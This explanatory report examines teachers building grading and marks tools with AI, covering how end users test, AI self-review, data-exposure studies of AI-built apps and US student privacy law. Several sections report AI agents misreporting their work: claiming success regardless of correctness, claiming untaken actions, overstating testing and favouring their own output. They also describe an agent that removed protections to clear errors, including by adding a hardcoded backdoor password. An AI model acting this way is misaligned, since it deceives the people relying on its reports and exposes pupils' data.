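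Professional developers plan tests because other people will rely on their software. End users, who program to do their own jobs, care first about the job and rarely plan their tests. Ko and colleagues describe testing by professionals as "cautious" and testing by end users as "overconfident". End users seldom write down what a program should do, and may not be fully aware of their own requirements. For example, a teacher may always treat pupils who were ill in the same way without having put the rule into words. This makes testing harder, because testing means comparing the program's output with a known right answer.

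The overconfidence appears in experiments where people judged whether spreadsheet values were correct. Depending on the study, 5% to 23% of their judgments were wrong, and they were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. A teacher's feeling that a mark is wrong therefore deserves more weight than her feeling that it is right. Ko and colleagues also cite experiments in which people became more overconfident when a program showed them results immediately but gave no sign of whether the results were correct. Vibe coding creates the same conditions when it produces a finished-looking page a few minutes after the request.

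People sometimes have sensible reasons not to test a tool. The survey describes a model called attention investment, in which people weigh the benefit they expect from an action against the effort it takes and the risk that the effort will be wasted. A teacher who needs a mark calculator by Friday would have to spend time testing it now, and would gain only if there were an error, which she doubts. Skipping the testing may be reasonable for a tool she will use once. But such tools often outlast the job they were made for or spread to colleagues, as happened with the classroom tools in CoSN's example.

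### How many errors people find when they look

Even people who search for errors miss many of them. Panko reports nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants in total inspected spreadsheets and found 60% of the errors on average. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a workbook and asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to correct them.

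| Source | Who inspected | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Panko, nine experiments | Individuals, spreadsheets | 60% |
| Panko, 1999 experiment | Individuals, one spreadsheet | 63% |
| Panko, 1999 experiment | Teams of three, same spreadsheet | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid | Individual professionals | 72% (corrected) |
| Bishop and McDaid | Individual students | 58% (corrected) |
| Panko, software industry data | Individuals, program code | 20% to 40% |
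| Panko, software industry data | Teams, program code | 60% to 80% |

Panko's explanation is that people notice few of their own mistakes. They remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many remain, so fixing several can make them more confident. In an unpublished study he mentions, spreadsheet developers could not see how their work could contain an error after so much testing. They also thought it would be crazy to spend 20% to 40% of their time on testing, the share he thinks is probably necessary.

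Some errors are much harder to find than others. In one experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, seven of the 14 errors were each missed by more than 60% of the participants, and nobody found all 14. Teams find more errors because their members miss different ones, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) attributes almost all of the gain to the errors that are hardest for individuals to find. A teacher who builds a tool for her own class usually has no team to find the errors she misses.

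Familiarity can also make people careless. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook tested whether spending was above 7,000, but the instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula twice, for less than 15 seconds each time on average. Bishop and McDaid suggest that they understood the logic at a glance, so they did not read the number closely. When a different formula pointed to the wrong cell on another sheet, 38% of the professionals corrected it, and another 46% noticed the problem but made the wrong correction.

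Careful inspection is also slow. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 distinct formulas. At that pace, the 12-formula gradebook described earlier would take about 27 minutes, and one person would probably still miss more than a third of the errors.

The participants in these experiments knew there were errors to find and could read the formulas. A teacher checking an AI-written gradebook has neither advantage.

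### How teachers and experts test

For *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding*, Jiaju Lin and Ellen Wenting Zou of Pennsylvania State University watched people build and check tools with AI. They recruited 15 trainee teachers and 13 serving teachers, none with a programming background, and 10 expert developers who regularly used AI coding assistants. Each person gave an interview by video call, spent 30 minutes building an educational web app while sharing their screen and thinking aloud, then discussed the work. The teachers all used the same AI platform and chose what to build. The experts used their usual tools and worked from requirements the teachers had produced, so they also faced real classroom problems.

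The teachers tested almost entirely by hand, and their tests covered little. One trainee, who had made a reading assistant, "didn't try all the wrong answers" and had checked only that the first question led to the next, a test that an app can pass while still marking answers wrongly.

The teachers were much more demanding about things they knew well. One serving teacher rejected red feedback for children because it looked too much like an error message. A trainee asked for slower animations and more encouraging responses. Another serving teacher thought young pupils would lose patience with a slow app, and changed it from a classroom activity to an after-school one. A teacher can judge all of these by looking at the page, but she can't see a wrong calculation in the code behind it.

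Some teachers tried to understand how the code was organised, but its complexity overwhelmed them. The experts did not read it line by line either. They divided the app into parts and tested each one separately, and some wrote down what would count as success before they started. They had AI systems generate test cases for the common ways of using the app. Their advantage seems to have come more from deciding what to test than from reading code.

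Even so, the experts found errors harder to spot than before. One complained that poor-quality code used to show reviewers where to concentrate, whereas AI-written code is all "so clean and formal". Untidy code was a sign that its author might have been careless, but AI-written code can be neat even when its rules are wrong.

Lin and Zou did not count the errors left in the finished apps, so nobody knows how many more errors the experts' methods would have caught. The sessions were also short, and a teacher about to use a tool with real pupils might test it more thoroughly.

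### Knowing the risk without being able to check

A builder can know that AI-written code is often faulty and still be unable to check it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-programmers, novices and professional developers. All three groups tended to agree that the code is useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly.

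The typical non-programmer agreed that they sometimes give up on debugging because they cannot understand the AI's code, while the typical professional disagreed. Non-programmers were also more likely to ask the AI to try again instead of finding the fault themselves. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. Some non-programmers, but no professionals, said they never check it.

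Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", but present it as a hypothesis because it relies on self-reports. Some of the answers also count against it. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they ran unchecked code or trusted code they did not understand, and the typical non-programmer claimed to test or review code carefully. A teacher who has clicked through an app from start to finish may well believe she has tested it carefully. Practice seemed to matter more than group, since people who spent more hours a week coding without AI also checked AI-written code more often.

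People who can program miss hidden errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed a check, and in others it contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks, did not run a test that could expose the fault, or misread the evidence when they had it.

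In interviews for the same study, regular AI users said they checked the AI's work less as it kept succeeding. One of them became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. A teacher whose gradebook has run all term without an error message has had no such warning.

### Random records and awkward ones

The chance of finding an error depends heavily on which cases a teacher tests. Take again the gradebook tool that counts excused work as zero and so gives 12 of 150 pupils (8%) the wrong grade. The teacher picks some pupils at random and works out their grades by hand. She can find the error only if she picks at least one of the 12, and for *n* records the chance of that is

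1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ.

| Records checked | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 36 | 95% |

The formula treats each pick as independent. Picking 20 different pupils from a group of 150 gives a slightly better chance, 83%. Either way, a teacher who calculates 20 grades by hand has nearly a one in five chance of missing an error that affects 12 pupils. If a rounding fault affects only one of the 150 pupils, checking 20 records has a 13% chance of finding it.

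She would find the excused-work error at once if she invented a pupil with one excused piece, worked out the right grade and entered the marks, but she would first have to think of that case. If excused work had occurred to her, she would probably have mentioned it in her request, and the tool might have handled it correctly. A rule missing from the request is therefore likely to be missing from the tests. Five invented pupils with complete marks would never reveal the error, but random records from a real class might, since they can include situations she did not think of.

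The table is also based on the assumption that the teacher recognises a wrong grade whenever she checks one. If she noticed only 60% of them, as people do with errors in spreadsheets, her chance of finding a wrong grade would fall to 22% if she checked five records and 63% if she checked 20. The 60% is only a rough guess for this task, because comparing two grades is easier than inspecting formulas. But if she also forgets excused work in her own calculation, her answer will match the tool's every time.

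### Asking the AI whether its work is right

Some builders skip checking the code or leave it to the AI. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 132 accounts of how vibe coders check their code, mostly from blogs, forums and news articles. In 36% of the accounts people skipped checks, in 18% they trusted the code without question, and in 10% they asked the AI to find its own mistakes. Only 29% described testing or editing the code by hand. These shares are rough, because people who write about vibe coding online are not a representative sample.

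If an AI system wrongly assumes that excused work counts as zero, it will probably make the same assumption when the teacher asks whether the tool is right. Nothing in the chat would correct it, because she never stated the rule.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes this problem in business software, where an AI agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. When the agent's code was faulty, the software returned an error message, so the agent could respond, but nothing warned it when it broke a company policy. In one case, it made up a rule that damaged LED boards must be stored in the fridge.

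AI agents also overestimate how well they have done. The three coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) succeeded at 22% to 35% of their tasks, and all three overestimated their chances of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents claimed actions they had not taken or overstated how much they had tested. The "verified" messages that Mancas and Mancas received while *SchoolTrips* still had bugs fit this pattern.

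AI models also tend to favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier output more favourably than identical output that they were told came from another model. All ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's.

Asking the model to review its work in a new chat, where it has no record of having written the code, made little difference in one study. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model scored 28.6% in a new chat and 27.1% in the original one, on a measure that combines how many errors a review finds with how many of its reports are correct. The difference could be due to chance.

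One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. The figures for the original model are less certain because Song discarded one set of reviews after failing to confirm that they were the model's unedited output.

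*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) provides the best evidence for asking the AI to check its own code anyway. Models modernised existing code and then judged whether it still behaved the same way. In 262 cases, a model changed the behaviour by mistake. The models noticed about two-thirds of their own errors and approved the other 83 (31.7%). They approved 36% of the errors in how the code handled numbers, which matter most in a gradebook. Five models caught nearly all of their own errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%. Models that made fewer errors were not reliably better at catching them, so a teacher cannot assume that a model that writes good code will also review it well.

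If 30% of tools like the teacher's contain a hidden error, and the AI approves every correct tool and 31.7% of the faulty ones, its approval lowers the chance that her tool is faulty from 30% to 12%. If the AI approves all of its own mistakes, the chance stays at 30%. For an unstated grading rule, the chance is probably closer to 30%, because the models in the experiment could compare the new code with the old, while the teacher's AI has no correct version to compare with. These studies used models older than the best available in December 2026. Newer ones may catch more errors and may be more likely to ask about a missing rule, but someone still has to give them the school's policy.

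An AI's report that it has found a problem is also weak evidence. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code or to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. A reviewing model can also break working code, which is why *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the errors a reviewer introduces separately from those it fixes. A teacher who tells the AI to fix whatever it finds may therefore end up with a new error.

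## How often do AI-built apps expose the data they hold?

In scans by security companies, about 3% to 21% of apps with an online database exposed personal data, or something that looked like it, to visitors who had not logged in. These scans check only what a stranger can see. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited the code of 200 AI-built apps and found that 64% had a fault in access control, the rules on who may see or change which record. None of these figures comes from schools, but the same faults could occur in a tool that holds a class list.

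### How a class list becomes public

Suppose a teacher asks an AI system for a page where each pupil logs in and sees her own marks.

1. The AI system creates a table in an online database, with one row for each of the 30 pupils. A row holds a name, an email address and the marks.
2. A pupil logs in, and the code in her browser requests the marks.
3. The database has no rule about who may read the table, so it returns all 30 rows.
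4. The page picks out the pupil's own row and displays it. The other 29 rows are now on her computer too, although the page does not show them.
5. If a stranger sends the same request without logging in, the database returns the 30 rows again.

The login in this app controls only what the page displays. With proper access control, the server or the database would identify who sent each request and return only what that person may see.

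Row-level security does this inside the database by attaching a rule to a table, for example that a pupil may read a row only if it contains her ID. The database applies the rule to every request, whichever page or program sent it. With that rule in place, step 3 returns one row and step 5 returns none.

The setting matters most in apps that use Supabase, the database service that Lovable connects to most often. In these apps the browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). Supabase intends the key to be public. But the arrangement is safe only if the row-level rules are right, according to *Aikido*, a Supabase page about a security scanner. AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

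An access rule can also be too loose. If it lets any logged-in user read the table of marks, every pupil can see the whole class's marks, and so can a stranger if the app lets anybody sign up. A rule that lets each pupil edit her own row is reasonable if the row holds only her profile, but it lets her change her marks if they are in the same row.

The teacher is unlikely to notice any of this by using the app. When she logs in, she correctly sees 30 pupils. If she also logs in as an invented pupil, she correctly sees one row. The fault is in what the database sends to the browser, and neither screen shows it.

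### An audit of 200 apps

Most earlier research on the security of AI-written code tested short pieces of code or changes to existing programs. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of the code suggested by GitHub Copilot contained a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone read, change or delete what they should not. Its prompts targeted known weaknesses, and a programmer might have caught the flaws before using the code. SusVibes, a newer benchmark, has AI agents change several files in an existing program. Neither shows how safe an app is when AI has written nearly all of it and somebody has put it online.

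The researchers searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces of two AI building tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They removed projects that were tiny, huge or poorly documented, then kept those where the AI had made the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. That left 9,041 apps, of which 8,695 were web apps. Of these, 984 had a working public link, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random.

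Four AI audits of each app, using two AI systems and two sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports. Merging reports of the same flaw left 2,125. Another AI agent ran harmless tests on the live app to check whether each flaw was real, and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked each of these separately and counted a flaw only if both judged that someone could exploit it, which left 1,186.

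Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the typical faulty app had six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws as Critical or High, the top two of four severity levels. The five most widespread kinds of flaw appear below, with what each could mean in a tool that shows pupils their marks.

| Kind of flaw | What it could mean in a marks tool | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | A pupil can open or change another pupil's marks | 64.0% |
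| Injection | Text typed into a form runs as a command | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | Someone gets in without a valid login | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | Outsiders can read stored passwords or keys | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | A server setting leaves something open | 36.5% |

About 77% of the access control flaws were in server code, which builders never see if they test only the page. The researchers rated 268 of the 339 flaws as Critical or High.

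The 91% figure includes apps whose only flaw may be minor, such as poor records of who logged in, so it is not the share of apps that expose data. Even an app with a serious flaw exposes nobody if it holds no personal data. The 64% figure for access control is more relevant to schools, but Deng and colleagues did not report how many of the apps held real people's records.

The audit does not seem to have missed much. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing its results and found nothing new. On a practice app with a known list of flaws, the audit's method found 95.7% of them.

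It is less clear how well the results apply to teachers' tools. The sample contains only apps with public code, made with two building tools, and their builders' skill is unknown. The Claude Code apps and the Lovable apps gave similar results when analysed separately, which makes it somewhat more likely that the results hold for other building tools. But the study did not specifically seek out school apps, and a teacher who builds in Lovable may never put the code on GitHub. People who do may be more experienced than the teacher, or they may be hobbyists who expected no visitors.

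Larger apps had more flaws in total but fewer per line. The 15 apps with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 flaws each, while the 24 with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4. A teacher's tool is probably at the small end, and the researchers left out apps with fewer than 500 lines.

There is no good comparison figure for human programmers. OWASP, which tracks web security risks, reports broken access control in 3.74% of the apps in its data, far below 64%. Deng and colleagues print the two figures side by side but warn against comparing them, because OWASP's data differ in scope and in how the flaws were detected. They conclude only that injection and login flaws are relatively more prominent in AI-built apps.

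### Rules that nobody asked for

To explain the flaws, two of the researchers studied the faulty code, its comments and its change history. They grouped the 1,186 flaws under eight causes, reworded here in plainer language.

| Cause | What happened | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rules | The code lacks a protection that the user never requested | 55.5% |
| Design for a demonstration | The AI used a stand-in, such as fake encryption, to get the app running | 14.7% |
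| Protection in one place only | A new check covered new code but not older code, or the reverse | 9.3% |
| Repairs that removed protection | The AI cleared an error by weakening a security check | 8.4% |
| Steps left to the user | The app was safe only if the user did something she may not have known about | 6.1% |
| Unfinished work | The AI marked a task for later and never returned to it | 4.2% |
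| Invented technical facts | The code relied on something that does not exist | 1.1% |
| Unsafe requests | The user asked for something insecure and got it | 0.8% |

More than half of the flaws come from rules that the person requesting the app never stated. For example, a teacher may ask for a page where pupils log in and see their marks, but not say that the server must refuse everyone else and scramble stored passwords. She may not know that she needs to specify these rules, and because the app works without them, nothing prompts her to ask.

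Unstated grading rules cause faults in the same way, but each school sets its own policy on excused work, so the user has to state it. Security rules are nearly the same for every app that holds personal data, so an AI system could apply them without being prompted. Security flaws should therefore be easier to prevent than wrong grades. In the paper's experiment, better instructions made them rarer but did not eliminate them.

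The 55.5% figure involves some guesswork because the researchers could see the code but seldom the conversation that produced it. They say the category of unsafe requests is so small because they could identify one only when a copy of it survived in the project. Some users may also have asked for a protection that the AI system left out, and the resulting flaw would look the same as if they had never asked.

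Repairs that remove protection are a particular danger for people who do not program. In one app, the login service returned an error, and the AI agent got round it by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. Pasting an error message back to the AI is usually sensible, but some error messages mean that a security check is working. If a page fails with "permission denied" and a teacher asks the AI to get rid of the message, the quickest repair is to give everyone permission. The page then works, so the teacher has no reason to think that the repair did anything else.

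Unfinished work caused only 50 flaws, but the researchers rated 90% of them as Critical or High. One app logged people in by email address alone. The code contained a comment that the password check would be added once the database could store passwords, but the app went online without it. A teacher who tested the app with her email address and password would get in and conclude that the login worked.

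A careful builder can also expose data by missing a step that the AI left to the user. One AI agent wrote code that saved database backups as files inside the project, which was safe only if the user kept them out of the public copy. The user published the whole project, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced programmer would probably have known to exclude the files.

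### What security companies found

Security companies have scanned far more apps than any researcher could audit. They look from outside, usually without an account, for data that anyone can fetch. They sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to publish alarming totals. Those totals often include things that a school would not call a leak.

Some apps are public without having a security flaw. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli company, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the building tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had listed many of the apps. Axios confirmed several cases itself. Red Access was looking for unauthorised use of AI by companies'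 employees, so the figure of 5,000 does not cover every kind of sensitive data or show how often pupils' records are exposed.

Other scans concentrated on Supabase. UpGuard read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in and found personal data in more than half, according to *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026). Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page selling a rival scanner, reports that UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites and that 9,104 of the databases held personal data. That is about 3% of the sites. UpGuard looked for only one table in each database, so it would have missed an open list of pupils in a table with a different name. UpGuard blames apps written by AI coding agents, but not every site that uses Supabase is AI-built.

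Cornelißen describes a scan of Lovable projects alone, which the Hamburg company Crissy Field carried out with the newspaper Handelsblatt. It covered the 34,545 projects that used Supabase, out of 159,041 found in a public web archive. Of these 34,545 projects, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. The records included email addresses in 7,403 projects, which is 21% of the Supabase projects and 30% of those that sent records. The exposed data also included more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and over 200,000 chat messages.

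Many apps are supposed to send records to everyone. A page of club fixtures needs no login, and some of the email addresses were public contact details or test data. For this reason, Crissy Field says the 30% is not a confirmed leak rate. It also says the projects in the web archive do not represent all Lovable apps. In a smaller check in May, Christopher Helm looked at 670 German websites and found nearly half of the Supabase databases open, but an open database may hold nothing private.

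Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers apps made with five building tools, all using Supabase. About half of the 6,185 flaws found were low-severity or purely informational, and 173 apps (16%) had a critical one. An earlier scan, cited in TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, found critical flaws in 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps.

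| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access | 380,000 public items from four tools | Sensitive corporate data | 1.3% |
| UpGuard | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | Personal data open to anyone | 3% |
| Earlier Lovable scan | 1,645 Lovable apps | Critical flaws | 10% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built apps using Supabase | Critical flaws | 16% |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Records with email addresses, sent without login | 21% |
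| Symbiotic Security | The same 1,072 apps | Any flaw at all | 98% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in the third column. The scans that counted open personal data, or signs of it, found rates of 3% and 21%. The 3% is probably too low for AI-built apps, because UpGuard tried one table per site, and the 21% is too high, because it includes addresses that were meant to be public.

These scans could also miss data exposed to other pupils in the class, the people most likely to look at its marks. A scanner without an account cannot tell whether one logged-in pupil can read another's record. Auditing the code can reveal this, which is one reason Deng and colleagues found access control flaws in so many more apps.

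Newer tools may have lower exposure rates than any of these figures. According to Abbi Labs, Supabase stopped opening new tables to outside requests by default on 30 October 2026. Tables that already existed keep their old settings, so a marks tool built last spring is as open as before. A new table must still be opened for the browser to read from it, and its safety then depends on its row-level rules.

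### An exam app and the question of who is responsible

In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, examined an education app for exams and grades that was hosted on Lovable. Lovable had featured the app on its showcase page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, and that the app exposed 18,697 user records. These included 4,538 student accounts, some from the University of California's Berkeley and Davis campuses, and some of the users were probably minors.

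The worst flaw was a reversed login check, which gave full access to visitors who had not logged in and blocked those who had. A similar reversal caused errors in Ireland's calculated grades. The login check presumably guarded functions that ordinary users rarely needed, or they would have complained about being locked out. Full access to an app that handles grades would normally let a stranger change them as well as read them.

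None of the reports says that a teacher made the app, and it had far more users than a class tool would. But thousands of people had used it before Khan examined it, so an app's popularity doesn't prove that it is safe.

Lovable drew criticism for its position that users are responsible for dealing with security problems before they publish, according to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*. The company had said much the same the year before about a flaw that affected many apps at once, listed as CVE-2025-48757 in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. According to the catalogue's description, given in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), weak row-level security in sites generated by Lovable up to 15 April 2025 let outsiders read or write to the database without logging in. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

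Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-48757*, is labeled "disputed". When Handelsblatt confronted Lovable in 2026, the company called open databases an industry-wide problem. Its documentation still makes users responsible for checking that an app is secure enough for its purpose.

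Lovable's view has some merit, because only the builder knows whether a table lists library books, which everyone may read, or pupils with medical needs. A platform that locked every table would break many harmless apps. But the builder can take on that responsibility only if she knows that row-level security exists and can tell whether the rules are right. Deng and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between responsibility and capability, because the AI does most of the design and leaves the security to the person least able to judge it. Before publishing an app, a platform could at least ask the builder, in plain words, who should be able to read each list.

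A school that lets staff use such a platform should assume that the platform will not accept the blame. The platform itself can also fail. The Next Web reports that, in a later incident, Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days. Even perfect access rules in a teacher's app may not help if the service that hosts it leaks data.

### Commercial suppliers leak too

Schools that avoid homemade tools usually buy software, and bought software also exposes data. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to get into PowerSchool, a company that sells student record systems, and copied the records of tens of millions of students. CitySourced, which supplies software to governments, kept a database that anyone with a browser could open, according to *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Thousands of the documents in it were full of personal information.

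Childcare apps written by professional developers before vibe coding have had similar problems. Gruber, Höfig and Golla (2022) examined Android apps that childcare centres use for administration and found vulnerabilities that could let outsiders reach personal data. The apps also contained many services from other companies, including trackers.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of school suppliers expose data in a given year, so we can't compare their rate with those for AI-built apps. But a single breach at a large supplier can expose more than ten million students, while it would take about 67,000 leaking tools with 150 students each to expose ten million. Suppliers may well be the greater danger per student.

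That does not make a homemade tool safer. A large supplier attracts skilled thieves, but it normally has staff who watch for intruders and can tell schools what the thieves took. A teacher's tool may attract nobody for years, but if someone does read the marks, there may be no log of it. The homemade tool also rarely replaces the supplier's system. Pupils' names and marks usually stay in the school's main record system, and the teacher's app holds a second copy, so the school has both risks.

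## What does United States law require of a tool a teacher made?

United States law has no separate rules for software that teachers make, so a vibe-coded tool must meet the same privacy requirements as one the school bought. Those requirements mostly concern who receives pupils' information and do little to ensure that the tool gives correct answers. They do not apply to a tool that holds only invented pupils. Before anyone enters a real class list into a tool, the school generally needs the parents' written consent or real control over every company that receives the list. A teacher who signs up for an app-building platform on her own often has neither.

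The main federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which protects student records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers what online services collect from children under 13. Many states have added student privacy laws, some of them stricter. No court decision or federal guidance appears to deal specifically with tools that school staff build with AI, so lawyers could reasonably disagree on several points.

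### Where one class list goes

Suppose a sixth-grade teacher wants a page where each of her 28 pupils can see their own marks. She opens an account on an app-building platform with her personal email address, clicks "I agree", and pastes in her class list, with names and marks, so that the AI can see how the data is laid out. The platform sends her request, including the list, to the company whose AI model writes the code. The finished app stores the list with a separate database company. Each time a pupil logs in, the app also sends that pupil's marks to the AI model, which writes a sentence of encouragement.

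Three companies have received the names and marks of 28 children, and the teacher has dealt with only one of those companies. Others may have received this data too, since the database company may rent its computers from another firm.

| Who receives the data | What they receive | Rule that could allow it |
|---|---|---|
| App-building platform | The list she pasted in | Parents' consent, or FERPA's school-official exception |
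| AI model provider | The same list, then each pupil's marks | The same, if the school has authorised the platform to pass data on |
| Database company | The stored list | The same |
| Each pupil | Their own marks | FERPA does not stop a school from showing pupils their own records |
| Classmates or strangers, if access control fails | Everyone's marks | None |

### What FERPA protects

FERPA applies to schools and districts that receive certain kinds of funding from the U.S. Department of Education, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*. Nearly all public schools receive such funding, but many private schools do not.

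Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define education records as records that relate directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A record is information recorded in any way, including handwriting, video and computer files. A row in the teacher's database is therefore an education record, just like a line in a paper gradebook.

A school must not disclose personally identifiable information, and removing names does not always remove it. The definition also covers anything that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the student with reasonable certainty. Initials and birth dates in a small class could easily do that. The regulation also counts biometric records that a computer could use to recognise someone, including voiceprints and handwriting. A teacher who crops the names off scanned essays before sending them to an AI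 marking tool may still be sending information that identifies her pupils.

Schools generally need a parent's written consent before they disclose such information. Once a student turns 18 or starts college, the student gives consent instead. Permitting access counts as disclosure, so a database that anyone can open may break the rule even if there is no evidence that a stranger looked. The teacher would need signed forms for all 28 pupils, and each parent would have to know which companies would receive the marks. The class list would be missing any pupil whose parent refused.

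The law and regulations list 16 exceptions to the consent rule, according to Cody Venzke's 2025 written testimony to a House of Representatives committee. One covers directory information, such as names and email addresses, which a school may release if it has told parents which items it includes and let them opt out. A teacher could perhaps create logins from names under this exception, leaving out pupils whose parents had opted out. She could not use it to load the marks, because grades are not directory information.

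### A teacher's private notes

FERPA also excludes some notes that teachers keep for themselves. The exception covers records that stay in the sole possession of the person who made them, serve only as a personal memory aid, and are accessible to no one else except a temporary substitute.

The exception for "sole possession" notes probably does not cover a teacher's own gradebook, because marks that go into a report card are more than a memory aid, and the page in the example shows them to pupils. A private file of reminders about which pupils to call on fits the exception better. Even that becomes doubtful once a vibe-coded app stores the reminders online, because the companies that run the database and the platform may be able to read them. It seems to be unsettled whether storing a note with an outside company ends the teacher's "sole possession" of it. Notes in a single-file tool that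 keeps its data on the teacher's own computer are much more likely to qualify.

FERPA also does not count the grades pupils give each other's work as education records until the teacher collects and records them. If pupils type those grades into an app that saves them for the teacher, the grades have arguably been recorded at once.

### When a company counts as a school official

Teachers do not need consent to see their own pupils' marks, because a school may share records with school officials who have a legitimate educational interest in them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a contractor or other outside party can count as a school official too. Most school software relies on this exception. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) lists what the outside provider must do:

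1. It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
2. It meets the criteria for a school official with a legitimate educational interest that the school sets out in its yearly FERPA notice to parents.
3. It is under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps the records.
4. It uses the records only for authorised purposes and does not pass them on unless the school has authorised it and FERPA permits it.

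Storing marks is clearly work that school staff do, so the database company could meet the requirement about services. Giving the real class list to the AI model that writes the code is harder to justify. The model needs the columns, and a list of 28 invented pupils would provide those just as well. The school would struggle to name an educational interest that required real names at that step.

The yearly notice limits whom the school can treat as an official. If the notice mentions only employees, the exception does not cover any of the three companies. A teacher would probably not think to check the notice.

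It is also unclear whether a platform that a teacher chose on her own is working for the school. Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* cites the reasoning behind the exception, which is that outside providers qualify because they are "acting for" the school, not because they sell it products. A company that does not know of the school, and whose customer is a private individual, is not obviously acting for the school.

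The teacher's tool is most likely to fail FERPA's direct control requirement. FERPA does not require a written contract, but the U.S. Department of Education expects schools to establish control through one in most cases. A platform's standard terms can be enough if they contain all the necessary provisions on data access, use and protection.

The rule against passing data on applies to every company that handles the data, including the AI model provider and the database company. The teacher's platform may use subcontractors like these only if the school has authorised the arrangement. Education versions of a product may come with terms written for this purpose, but consumer versions often do not. Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* notes that ChatGPT Edu does not train on student data, while some consumer versions of ChatGPT and other chatbots have different policies.

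It is not entirely clear whether a company may use pupils' data to train its AI models under this exception. Under the 2014 guidance, a provider may use identifiable data to improve the applications a district has asked it to run, for example by filtering spam, and may use properly anonymised data to develop new products. Training a general AI model on identifiable marks looks more like developing a new product, but a company might call it improving the service. The guidance is more than a decade old and does not address this question.

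### What clicking "I agree" does

The U.S. Department of Education treats clicking to accept a provider's terms as equivalent to signing a contract. It recommends that districts decide when individual teachers may accept them, and that free services go through the same approval as paid ones.

Two of its examples are close to the sixth-grade teacher's case. In one, which the department presents as proper, a teacher picks a service from her district's approved list, accepts the terms and sets up accounts for the whole class. In the other, a teacher finds a photo-sharing app himself and accepts its terms without reading them. The terms let the company use the pupils' information for other purposes, including selling merchandise. The district finds out, concludes that the terms violate FERPA, blocks the app and starts negotiating to have the accounts deleted.

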